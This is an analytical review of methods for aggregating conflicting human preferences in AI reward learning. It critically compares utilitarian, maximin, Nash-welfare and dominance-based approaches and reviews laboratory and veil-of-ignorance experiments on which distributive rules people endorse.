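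The joint method assumes that all parties' rewards depend on the same three combinations of features, and it estimates those rewards more accurately than fitting each party separately. At n = 150 its error is 0.399, compared with 0.622 for separate fitting, and at n = 3,000 the errors are 0.119 and 0.225. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, separate fitting would need about 3.6 times as many comparisons to match the joint method's error at n = 3,000. This is close to the ratio of free parameters, which is 4.3, since separate fitting estimates a 24 × 24 matrix with 576 free parameters and restricting that matrix to three underlying combinations leaves 135.

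The policies are harder to interpret, because Zhong and colleagues train theirs only for Nash welfare and then score it on the average and the minimum. They compare it with two pooled reward models, one that weights every answer equally and one that weights every party equally, rather than with a utilitarian or maximin policy. At every sample size, the Nash policy comes closer to the best average and the best minimum than the model that weights answers equally. Both pooled models also fall short of the best Nash welfare, and more data does not close the gap.

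Zhong and colleagues say this gap arises because one reward model cannot represent three clusters. The vote shares suggest a more specific reason. The compromise beats the reference response in 84% of answers, each specialist does so in about 74%, and a neutral response in 73%. The pooled model has enough free weights to match these shares exactly, so with unlimited data it selects the compromise on every prompt, as would the response-level minimum. The Nash policy scores higher by giving each cluster its favourite response on one prompt and a response it dislikes on the other two.

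Pooling therefore does worse here because it compromises too much, whereas the usual complaint is that it ignores minorities. The pooled policy scores only 0.056 lower than the Nash policy on the average and 0.083 lower on the lowest value. With enough data, the Nash policy's shortfall on each measure should be about half the pooled policy's. Whether taking turns is fairer than compromising on every prompt depends on the stakes, as it did for the coin toss in Example 2.

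The two pooled models have the same limit because every cluster supplies 12n answers in total, so the design doesn't show what happens when one cluster answers more often than another. A second, smaller simulation covers this case with two parties, three responses and 500 repetitions. Party 1 values the responses at 1, 0.1 and 0, and party 2 values them at 0.2, 1 and 0. Party 2 answers twice as many comparisons as party 1. Giving both parties equal weight selects the first response, while pooling all the answers selects the second. A developer who knows which party gave each answer could correct this by reweighting the answers, without learning separate reward models.

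The simulation also lets Zhong and colleagues check the width of the pessimistic method's margins against the true rewards, which a developer working with real annotators would not know. With the multiplier set to 2.4 (they give it as 2.6 when describing the set-up), the margins contain the true rewards for all 24 parties at once in 99.15% of runs, well above the 95% target. A real developer would have to choose the margin some other way.

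### Groups played by GPT-4

Chakraborty and colleagues test maximin training (MaxMin-RLHF) on language models. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continues film reviews from the IMDb dataset. An 80% majority prefers positive reviews and a 20% minority prefers short ones. Both groups are simulated, the majority by a sentiment classifier and the minority by text length. Ordinary pooled training produces positive reviews that are longer than the minority wants, while MaxMin-RLHF produces reviews that are both positive and short. A short review can easily be positive, so the two preferences barely conflict. The experiment therefore shows that pooled training can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would barely affect the majority.

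Their larger experiment uses Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing tastes:

- answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow
- concise answers, or answers with all the background
- friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones

GPT-4 simulates every user, following a one-line instruction for each group. Each group has 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth round of clustering, the algorithm has sorted all of them into the correct groups. This is an easy test of clustering because everyone in a group follows the same instruction.

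The first pair shows how pooling affects the reward model. When the groups are the same size, the pooled model correctly predicts 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group is ten times as large, the model correctly predicts 71.6% of its choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than random guessing.

The two groups must also have a good deal in common. When they disagree on a pair of responses, a single model can be right about only one of them, so its two accuracies add up to at most 100% plus the share of pairs on which the groups agree. If both groups judged the same pairs, accuracies of 66.8% and 70.4% mean that they agreed on at least 37% of them. A policy can therefore improve on the original model for both groups by learning what they agree on.

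After training, GPT-4 also judges each model against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, from the standpoint of each group. The table gives the unweighted average of the two groups' win rates and the lower of the two rates.

| Groups | Pooled, equal sizes: average / lowest | Pooled, ten to one: average / lowest | MaxMin-RLHF: average / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil and PhD student | 54.0 / 52.0 | 50.1 / 45.1 | 58.8 / 57.5 |
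| Concise and full | 53.9 / 53.7 | 50.0 / 46.0 | 55.3 / 54.5 |
| Friendly and unfriendly | 54.2 / 52.6 | 50.5 / 45.0 | 56.7 / 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF has a higher average and a higher minimum than pooled training in every row. A policy that maximised the average win rate would have an average at least as high as any other policy's, so this result shows that pooled training is a poor way to maximise the average, as the Pell Grant example already suggested. It doesn't show whether protecting the worst-off group lowers the average. To measure that, Chakraborty and colleagues would have needed one more policy for each pair of groups, trained on the plain average of the two reward models they had already learned.

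The fairest comparison is with the pooled model trained on equal groups, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from 30 users in each group, whereas the minority in the ten-to-one data had far fewer. Its lowest win rate is 5.5, 0.8 and 3.0 points higher than that of the equal-groups model. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The minority's losses at a ten-to-one ratio are easier to believe, because they appear in all three pairs and the reward model's accuracy also falls.

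Some of the majority's results also look like noise. In six of the nine runs with unequal groups, the majority did worse under pooled training than under MaxMin-RLHF, even though most of the pooled data came from its own members. In the other three runs it did better, by at most 1.05 points.

The experiment also uses two different standards for which group is worst off. During training, the algorithm compares raw expected rewards from two separately fitted reward models, and the published procedure includes no step to align their additive constants. The evaluation instead measures improvement over the original model. A group could therefore be worst off by the first standard and best off by the second. The mismatch seems to have done little harm here, since MaxMin-RLHF's win rates differ by at most 2.5 points in every pair.

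### When the minority supplies little data

Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the IMDb experiment with different minority shares. They find that under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's scores come close to the majority's only once the minority's share reaches roughly 20%.

They then compare MaxMin-RLHF with their own SharedRep-RLHF, which learns traits common to all groups, on two tasks with invented groups. For film reviews, the majority wants short texts, and the minority's score is 70% sentiment and 30% brevity. For school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, both groups give a correct answer 20% of the weight, and the other 80% goes to brevity for the majority and to detailed, Socratic explanation for the minority. The policy models are GPT-2 for the reviews and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the mathematics.

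The table shows the minority's mean score and its win rate against a maximin policy trained on the true scores. Under that policy, the minority's mean score is 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

| Task | Minority share | Score: MaxMin / SharedRep | Win rate: MaxMin / SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 21.4% / 25.3% |
| Reviews | 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 25.2% / 26.0% |
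| Reviews | 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 28.3% / 31.8% |
| Reviews | 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 24.0% / 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 / 0.310 | 19.9% / 29.7% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 / 0.288 | 4.9% / 25.3% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 / 0.293 | 11.4% / 28.9% |
| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 / 0.277 | 30.5% / 24.9% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 / 0.270 | 31.7% / 22.8% |

The gain of "up to 20%" that Mukherjee and colleagues report in their abstract is a lead of 20.4 percentage points over MaxMin-RLHF on mathematics, when the minority is 5% of the population. On reviews, the largest gain in win rate is 7.5 points. When the minority is 15% or 20%, MaxMin-RLHF does better on mathematics, by 5.6 and 8.9 points respectively. The method therefore helps most with very small minorities, as its designers expected, but its best result is so large in large part because MaxMin-RLHF did badly in that setting.

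The results are steadier on the reviews, where SharedRep-RLHF closes 34% to 44% of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF's score and that of the policy trained on the true rewards. Both methods still lose at least two-thirds of their comparisons with that policy.

The mathematics results are erratic. MaxMin-RLHF scores better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, and SharedRep-RLHF's score drops from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority grows from 1% to 20%. More data about a group should not make it worse off. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, far smaller than these differences, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the 20-point gain is reproducible.

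It is also unclear why sharing helped. The review task has two groups and K = 2 shared traits, so the two traits can be the two groups' own reward weights. The shared structure then imposes no constraint, and for rewards that are linear in fixed features, as the theory assumes, the best fit is identical to fitting each group separately. The mathematics task uses K = 16, which is even less restrictive. The gains must come from something else, perhaps from the way gradient descent trains the extra layer on both groups' data. A fairer test of the theory would have many groups and few traits, as in the simulation with 24 parties and three traits.

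These comparisons also report only the minority's scores. A policy could raise those scores by neglecting the majority, and the table would show only the improvement. Without the majority's scores for both methods, we can't calculate the average or even confirm that the minority is the worse-off group.

### Changes that no ranker opposes

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious method, SDPO, than either rule. SDPO starts from an existing policy and shifts probability from one output to another only if every person ranks the second at least as high. Nobody's expected reward can then fall, whatever rewards underlie the rankings. Unlike maximin, SDPO therefore doesn't need the constants or scales of those rewards.

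In Example 1, the method would move all of Q's probability to R, which no party ranks below Q, and leave P's probability unchanged. Starting from equal probabilities, it would end with P at one-third and R at two-thirds. In Example 2, where the two parties rank A, B and C in opposite orders, it would change nothing.

In the experiment, two simulated rankers judge a robot's paths through a two-dimensional space. Both prefer short paths, and one also favors paths that avoid certain grey regions. The starting policy imitates demonstrations that reflect both sets of preferences. Farajzadeh and colleagues measure each ranker's improvement in units of the standard deviation of that ranker's reward under the starting policy, and utilitarian welfare in units of the standard deviation of an equal mixture of the two rewards. The column of simple averages is calculated from their figures.

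| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Simple average | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a weighted sum of the true rewards | 0.843 | −0.404 | 0.22 | 0.549 |
| Self-play preference optimisation | 1.800 | −0.223 | 0.79 | 1.772 |
| SDPO | 0.620 | 0.438 | 0.53 | 1.090 |

Self-play preference optimisation trains the policy by having the rankers compare its outputs with one another. This method has the highest utilitarian score but leaves ranker 2 worse off than before training. SDPO is the only method that helps both rankers.

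Comparing those two methods gives a rough estimate of how much average improvement is lost by protecting the worse-off ranker, but the estimate depends on the units. SDPO raises the lowest improvement by 0.66 and lowers the simple average by 0.26, so the worse-off ranker gains about 2.5 units for each unit of average lost. The utilitarian score falls by 0.68, which makes the ratio about one to one. The ratios differ because one measure rescales each ranker's reward before averaging and the other rescales afterwards. This is the scale problem from the section on comparisons, and here it arises in an experiment where the true rewards are known.

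The policy in the first row of the table does not represent the utilitarian rule well. It has access to both rankers' true rewards but gets the lowest utilitarian score of the three. A policy that maximised an equal mixture of those rewards could not come last on that measure, so either the weights were unequal or the training went wrong. Farajzadeh and colleagues report that this policy collapsed to a single type of path despite a bonus for variety.

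SDPO aims for everybody to gain something and doesn't maximise the smallest gain. A maximin policy might have done better than 0.438 for the worse-off ranker, but the experiment didn't include one. Both rankers also liked short paths, which left plenty of room for changes that both would approve. With more people, unanimous improvements would usually be harder to find.

### Five real annotators

In the studies described so far, researchers created the disagreement themselves. Park and colleagues instead use people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, from a dataset that identifies each worker. They take the five workers with the most comparisons and sample 5,373 comparisons per worker for training and 1,238 for validation, so that each worker counts equally. They test GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B.

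The test measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the summary the worker chose. Park and colleagues compare one pooled model with personalised models that have a separate output for each worker or for each of two clusters of workers. On LLaMA 3 8B, the personalised models that could also adapt the upper 30% of the language model's layers beat the pooled model over three runs, with p-values below 0.006. Personalised models that trained only the final layer did worse than those that could adapt more layers.

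This is the best evidence here that real people differ in ways a pooled reward model misses. Each person had made thousands of comparisons of the same kind, so noise in individual answers is an unlikely explanation. But accuracy doesn't measure how much the differences matter to people. If a model predicts one worker's choices 5 percentage points less accurately than another's, that worker might strongly dislike the summaries a pooled policy would write, or might just be less consistent when choosing between summaries that are almost equally good. The five most active workers are also an unusual sample of the people who would read the summaries.

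In their aggregation experiment, Park and colleagues train separate reward models on ratings of a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, then combine the three rewards using their exponential formula at α = −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞. They never combine the five workers' rewards, and they leave out the pessimism that their theory requires. They report sample summaries of five posts, without scores.

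The samples give little reason to favour any value of α. In one post, a mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer plays "Gangnam Style" at full volume in revenge. At α = 1, the summary describes music loud enough to damage the house. At α = −∞, where the policy should maximise the lowest of the three quality scores, the summary describes the writer making a racket while asleep. A policy that did maximise the lowest score should avoid such an obvious factual mistake, so the accuracy model or the training probably fell short.

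Averaging over qualities also raises a different moral question from averaging over people. *MPO* (2025) describes the maximin objective as protecting the "worst-performing reward dimension", and in much of this literature a dimension can be either a group of users or a quality of the text. When the dimensions are qualities, the objection that the utilitarian rule treats separate people as one person doesn't apply, because nobody is wronged when a summary gains a lot of accuracy by losing a little coherence. The case for maximin then depends on whether a serious failure in one quality ruins the whole summary.

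### The price of a gain to the worst-off

The table lists the changes we can calculate from these studies. The rows use different units, so the two changes in a row can be compared only with each other.

| Study | Change of policy | Change in average | Change in lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, true rewards | Utilitarian optimum to maximin optimum | −0.083 | +1.25 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, mean of three pairs | Pooled training on equal groups to MaxMin-RLHF | +2.9 points | +3.1 points |
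| Chakraborty and colleagues, mean of three pairs | Pooled training at ten to one to MaxMin-RLHF | +6.7 points | +10.5 points |
| Farajzadeh and colleagues, simple average | Self-play to SDPO | −0.26 | +0.66 |

Only the first row compares the two rules, and it involves no learning. The second and third rows compare maximin with ordinary pooled training, which does worse on both measures. These results could give a developer who currently pools everyone's answers a reason to learn separate reward models, but not a reason to prefer the minimum to the average once those models exist. Neither policy in the last row is designed to maximize the average or the minimum.

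All of the parties in the table are synthetic. This helps in checking whether an algorithm works, since the researcher knows what each group wants. But the researcher also decides how sharply the groups disagree, which largely determines how much maximin lowers the average. When two groups both want brevity or correct answers, helping one does little harm to the other. If they wanted opposite responses to every prompt, and one group's gain always equaled the other's loss, every policy would have the same average, so treating the groups equally would not lower it. Maximin lowers the average a lot when one group is hard to please and the others have a lot to lose. In Example 1, moving from P to R raises the lowest value by 4 but lowers the average by 1.67. None of these experiments was designed to include such a case.

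The studies don't estimate, for real disagreement, how much training on the minimum lowers the average reward or how much training on the average lowers the minimum. A developer could estimate both with Park and colleagues' data by taking the five workers' reward models, choosing a convention for their constants and scales, training one policy on the average and one on the minimum, and asking the same five workers to judge the results. The language models in these tests have at most eight billion parameters, so it would also be worth testing whether a more capable model more often finds responses that suit everybody.

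None of the five studies trains a full leximin policy. Leximin would have made no difference in Zhong and colleagues' simulation, because each cluster gets the same value under all four policies with the highest minimum. With two groups, as in the language-model experiments, leximin differs from maximin only if one group's value reaches its limit while the other's can still rise. An experiment to distinguish the two rules would need a group like party 3 in Example 1, which gets the same value from Q and R while another party prefers R.

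## Experiments on which rule people endorse

Rawls predicted that people who did not know their own place in society would agree to put the worst-off first, while Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest average utility. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested Rawls's prediction by examining whether groups would agree unanimously and whether they would choose the principle that does most for the worst-off person.

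### Groups dividing income

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) pools this early research with later sessions. Students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw took part in groups of five. Each group read about four principles: the highest floor (the lowest income anyone receives), the highest average income, the highest average subject to a minimum floor, and the highest average subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. This table comes from a test of whether the students understood the principles.

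| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $36,000 | $17,000 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $36,000 | $48,000 | $69,000 | $36,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $29,000 | $14,600 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 | $146,000 | $36,400 |

Maximizing the floor selects distribution 2, and maximizing the average selects distribution 4. Requiring a floor of $11,500 also selects distribution 2, and limiting the range to $30,000 selects distribution 3.

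The group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. In the basic design, if everyone agreed on a principle, the researchers picked a distribution that fitted it and paid each member according to a randomly assigned place in that distribution. If the group could not agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Poland, where the researchers had mistakenly ended the session at the first impasse. The next table covers the 81 groups that chose a principle. The support scores come from individual rankings before and after the group's discussion and vote. A first place earned 30 points, a second place 20, and so on.

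| Principle | Groups choosing it | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a floor | about 63 | 24.18 | 25.95 |
| Highest average | 10 | 16.44 | 15.97 |
| Highest average with a range limit | about 7 | 11.34 | 10.59 |
| Highest floor | 1 | 8.21 | 7.47 |

Rawls was right that groups could agree, but they almost never agreed on his principle. Harsanyi's did only a little better.

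The students had ranked an average with a floor well ahead of the other rules before any discussion, which suggests that groups did not choose it merely as a compromise to reach unanimity. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the set-up. Some groups faced lower floors and higher ceilings, some started with a $40 credit and divided losses from it, and some read instructions that never mentioned justice. Only one group in 81 chose the highest floor, so none of these changes can have made that choice common.

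In the transcripts, the students worried about people going hungry, but also about whether anyone would work hard if the floor were too high. They agreed less on where to set the floor. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, and $19,700 in Poland.

This popular rule is neither utilitarian nor leximin. In Example 1, it selects R when the floor is 4, because P falls below the floor, and selects P when the floor is 1. If the policy can randomise, it can meet a floor of 4 by choosing P a quarter of the time and R otherwise, which gives party 3 exactly 4 and raises the average from 5.33 to 5.75. Above the floor, the rule violates Hammond equity. With a floor of 4, it ranks (5, 9) above (6, 7) because the total is higher.

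### An AI assistant behind the veil

Rawls called not knowing one's position the "veil of ignorance". In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) used this idea to ask how an AI assistant should divide its help. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some dense and some sparse, and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant to follow. Under "Collect as many trees as possible", it went to the dense fields, and under the other principle it went to the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control group knew their fields before choosing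 a principle, while those in the veil group learned theirs afterwards.

The table gives odds ratios comparing the veil group with the control group. If the control group were evenly split, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of the veil group favored helping the disadvantaged. The last column covers people who had benefited from their chosen principle but would lose by it in a new field.

| Study | People analysed | Choosing to help the disadvantaged | Keeping the same principle at a cost |
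|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Participants told the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the effect size. Gabriel and McKee (2023) report in *How can we build human values into AI?* that almost three-quarters of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. They also describe the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but the paper's result for the unlabelled principles contradicts this.

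In that exception, participants still saw bar charts of the harvests, but the veil had no clear effect without the words "most disadvantaged". The sample was small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, some of the support in the other studies may be for the description of the principle, and a developer choosing between two formulas would have no such description unless somebody wrote one.

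To see whether choices lasted, Weidinger and colleagues gave everyone a new field and asked what they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the larger repeat, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept theirs. The veil was therefore associated with lasting support only for helping the disadvantaged.

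But the veil may not have strengthened anyone's commitment. In the control group, a person in a sparse field could choose to help the disadvantaged simply because they benefited more from it, and would naturally switch after moving to a dense field. Nobody behind the veil could choose for that reason, so the two groups of supporters differed from the start, which could produce the same gap. Participants also gave up nothing by keeping a principle in a hypothetical round.

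Weidinger and colleagues attribute the choices more to fairness than to caution. In the basic task, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk and 2.5% or less for politics. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged could easily cite fairness as their reason. Choices in the version where people knew the others were bots are also harder to explain by fairness alone, because they affected no other people.

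### Why the two sets of results differ

Weidinger and colleagues did not offer an average with a floor, the favourite in the income experiments, but they suggest testing it. Its absence can't fully explain the difference in results, because Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students gave the plain average about twice the support score of the highest floor. They would probably have preferred the average if those had been the only options.

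The tasks differed in other ways too. The students talked about incentives to work, and some of the later groups earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in a sociology text before the researchers redistributed the money. In the harvesting task, nobody had earned the assistant's help. People may well accept a stronger priority for the worst-off when dividing a windfall than when taxing wages.

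Huang, Greene and Bazerman, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), found that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The utilitarian rule and leximin both favor this choice, so the result doesn't show which of the two rules people endorse. If death counts as 0 and survival as 1, saving five people out of six gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and saving one gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The lowest values tie, and leximin prefers the first list because its second-lowest value is higher. Maximin compares only the lowest values, so it is indifferent.

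### Rating what each rule produces

People can also judge a rule by its results without ever seeing the rule. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that a divided group could accept. Across training and evaluation, 3,211 people in Britain took part, in 746 groups of mostly four or five. The procedure went as follows:

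1. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. The model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each candidate, given that member's opinion.
4. A welfare function combined the predictions and selected a statement.
5. The members rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

The welfare functions were the power means described earlier, which range from the average through Nash welfare to the minimum. Most experiments used the average. With the average, on questions that divided the group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the selected statement in 40.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% when the same model wrote statements without the selection step. Selecting by the predicted average also raised the lowest rating in the group.

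In one published example of this, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only the third clearly wanted a ban.

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in the home (selected by the predicted average) | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ban only if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ban in the home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The statement with the highest average also has the highest minimum, even though it rejects what the third person asked for. Every welfare function in the family would select that statement in this case.

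In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by predicted average rating, Nash welfare or minimum rating, and had people rate all three kinds. None of the three scored best on the measure used to select it, although each should have. In the only statistically significant comparison, statements selected by the predicted average had higher minimum ratings than statements selected by the predicted minimum, the opposite of the expected result.

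Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already helps the strongest dissenters, so the rules select similar statements. Two problems from earlier sections could also have contributed to this similarity. Noise in the predictions usually affects their minimum more than their average, and the reward model learned only from each person's own comparisons, which don't fix a common level across people. Suppose three people's true ratings are (6, 6, 3) for one statement and (5, 5, 4) for another. If the model's scores for the third person are all 3 too high, the predicted minimum selects the first statement, but the true minimum selects the second. The average selects the first whether it uses the true ratings or the model's scores.

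The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent between the rules, since the rules may never have produced different enough statements. Members did notice when Bakker and colleagues left their opinions out of the model's input, and their agreement was about half a point lower than that of members whose opinions were included.

### What endorsement can show

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that if people reasoning impartially converge on a principle, their agreement gives it some ethical standing. They checked whether students' backgrounds were driving the choices and found that background explained only about 3% of the variation in initial support for the two most popular principles. Weidinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that such evidence can inform a moral question but can't settle it.

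The more modest position seems right, partly because a choice behind the veil mixes what people would risk for themselves with what they think is right for others. Someone may accept a gamble with their own income and still think it wrong to impose that gamble on others. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people gave the worst-off more priority when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. Caution about one's own prospects therefore can't fully explain the priority people give the worst-off, but it may explain much of it.

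Choices about income are also weak evidence of which rule people want for welfare. Suppose each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. A utilitarian would then choose distribution 2 from the students' test over distribution 4, even though average income is $400 lower in distribution 2, because raising the lowest income from $2,000 to $13,000 adds more welfare than is lost through lower incomes at the top. Distribution 2 is also better under leximin. A student who votes for a floor on income could therefore be a utilitarian about welfare, as Harsanyi was.

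Endorsement bears more directly on legitimacy. A company that trains one assistant for millions of people has a reason to use a rule they would accept, even if philosophers still dispute whether it is right. For this purpose, people must still support the rule after learning what it does in hard cases, such as giving up a large gain for 99 parties to secure a tiny gain for the hundredth. None of these experiments asked people about that tradeoff.

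### From income to a chatbot's answers

Everyone in the income experiments wanted more money, and a dollar taken from one person could go to another. Chatbot users often want different things from the same answer, and making it worse for one user does not automatically make it better for anyone else. The worst-off player in the harvesting task had a sparse field through bad luck, whereas the worst-off person in reward learning may hold an unpopular opinion, grade strictly or want something harmful. People who would help an unlucky player might not give any of these people the same priority.

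The favourite rule from the income experiments is especially hard to transfer to reward learning. The students could relate an income floor to hunger, housing and an official poverty line, but a reward of 4 has no such meaning. Adding 3 to everyone's rewards doesn't change the utilitarian, maximin or leximin choices, but it raises P's lowest value in Example 1 from 1 to 4, so P now meets a floor of 4. A developer would first have to tie the floor to something people recognise, perhaps whether the answer was usable at all.

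The veil of ignorance is also harder to apply here, because people can imagine not knowing whether they will be rich much more easily than they can set aside their view on abortion while deciding how an assistant should discuss it. Researchers could instead show people the answers that different policies give, along with how several groups judge those answers, and ask which policy the assistant should follow. Including a pair like Q and R would also show whether people prefer leximin to maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's highest-floor principle depended only on the lowest income, and Weidinger and colleagues offered no choice in which the two rules would favor different options.
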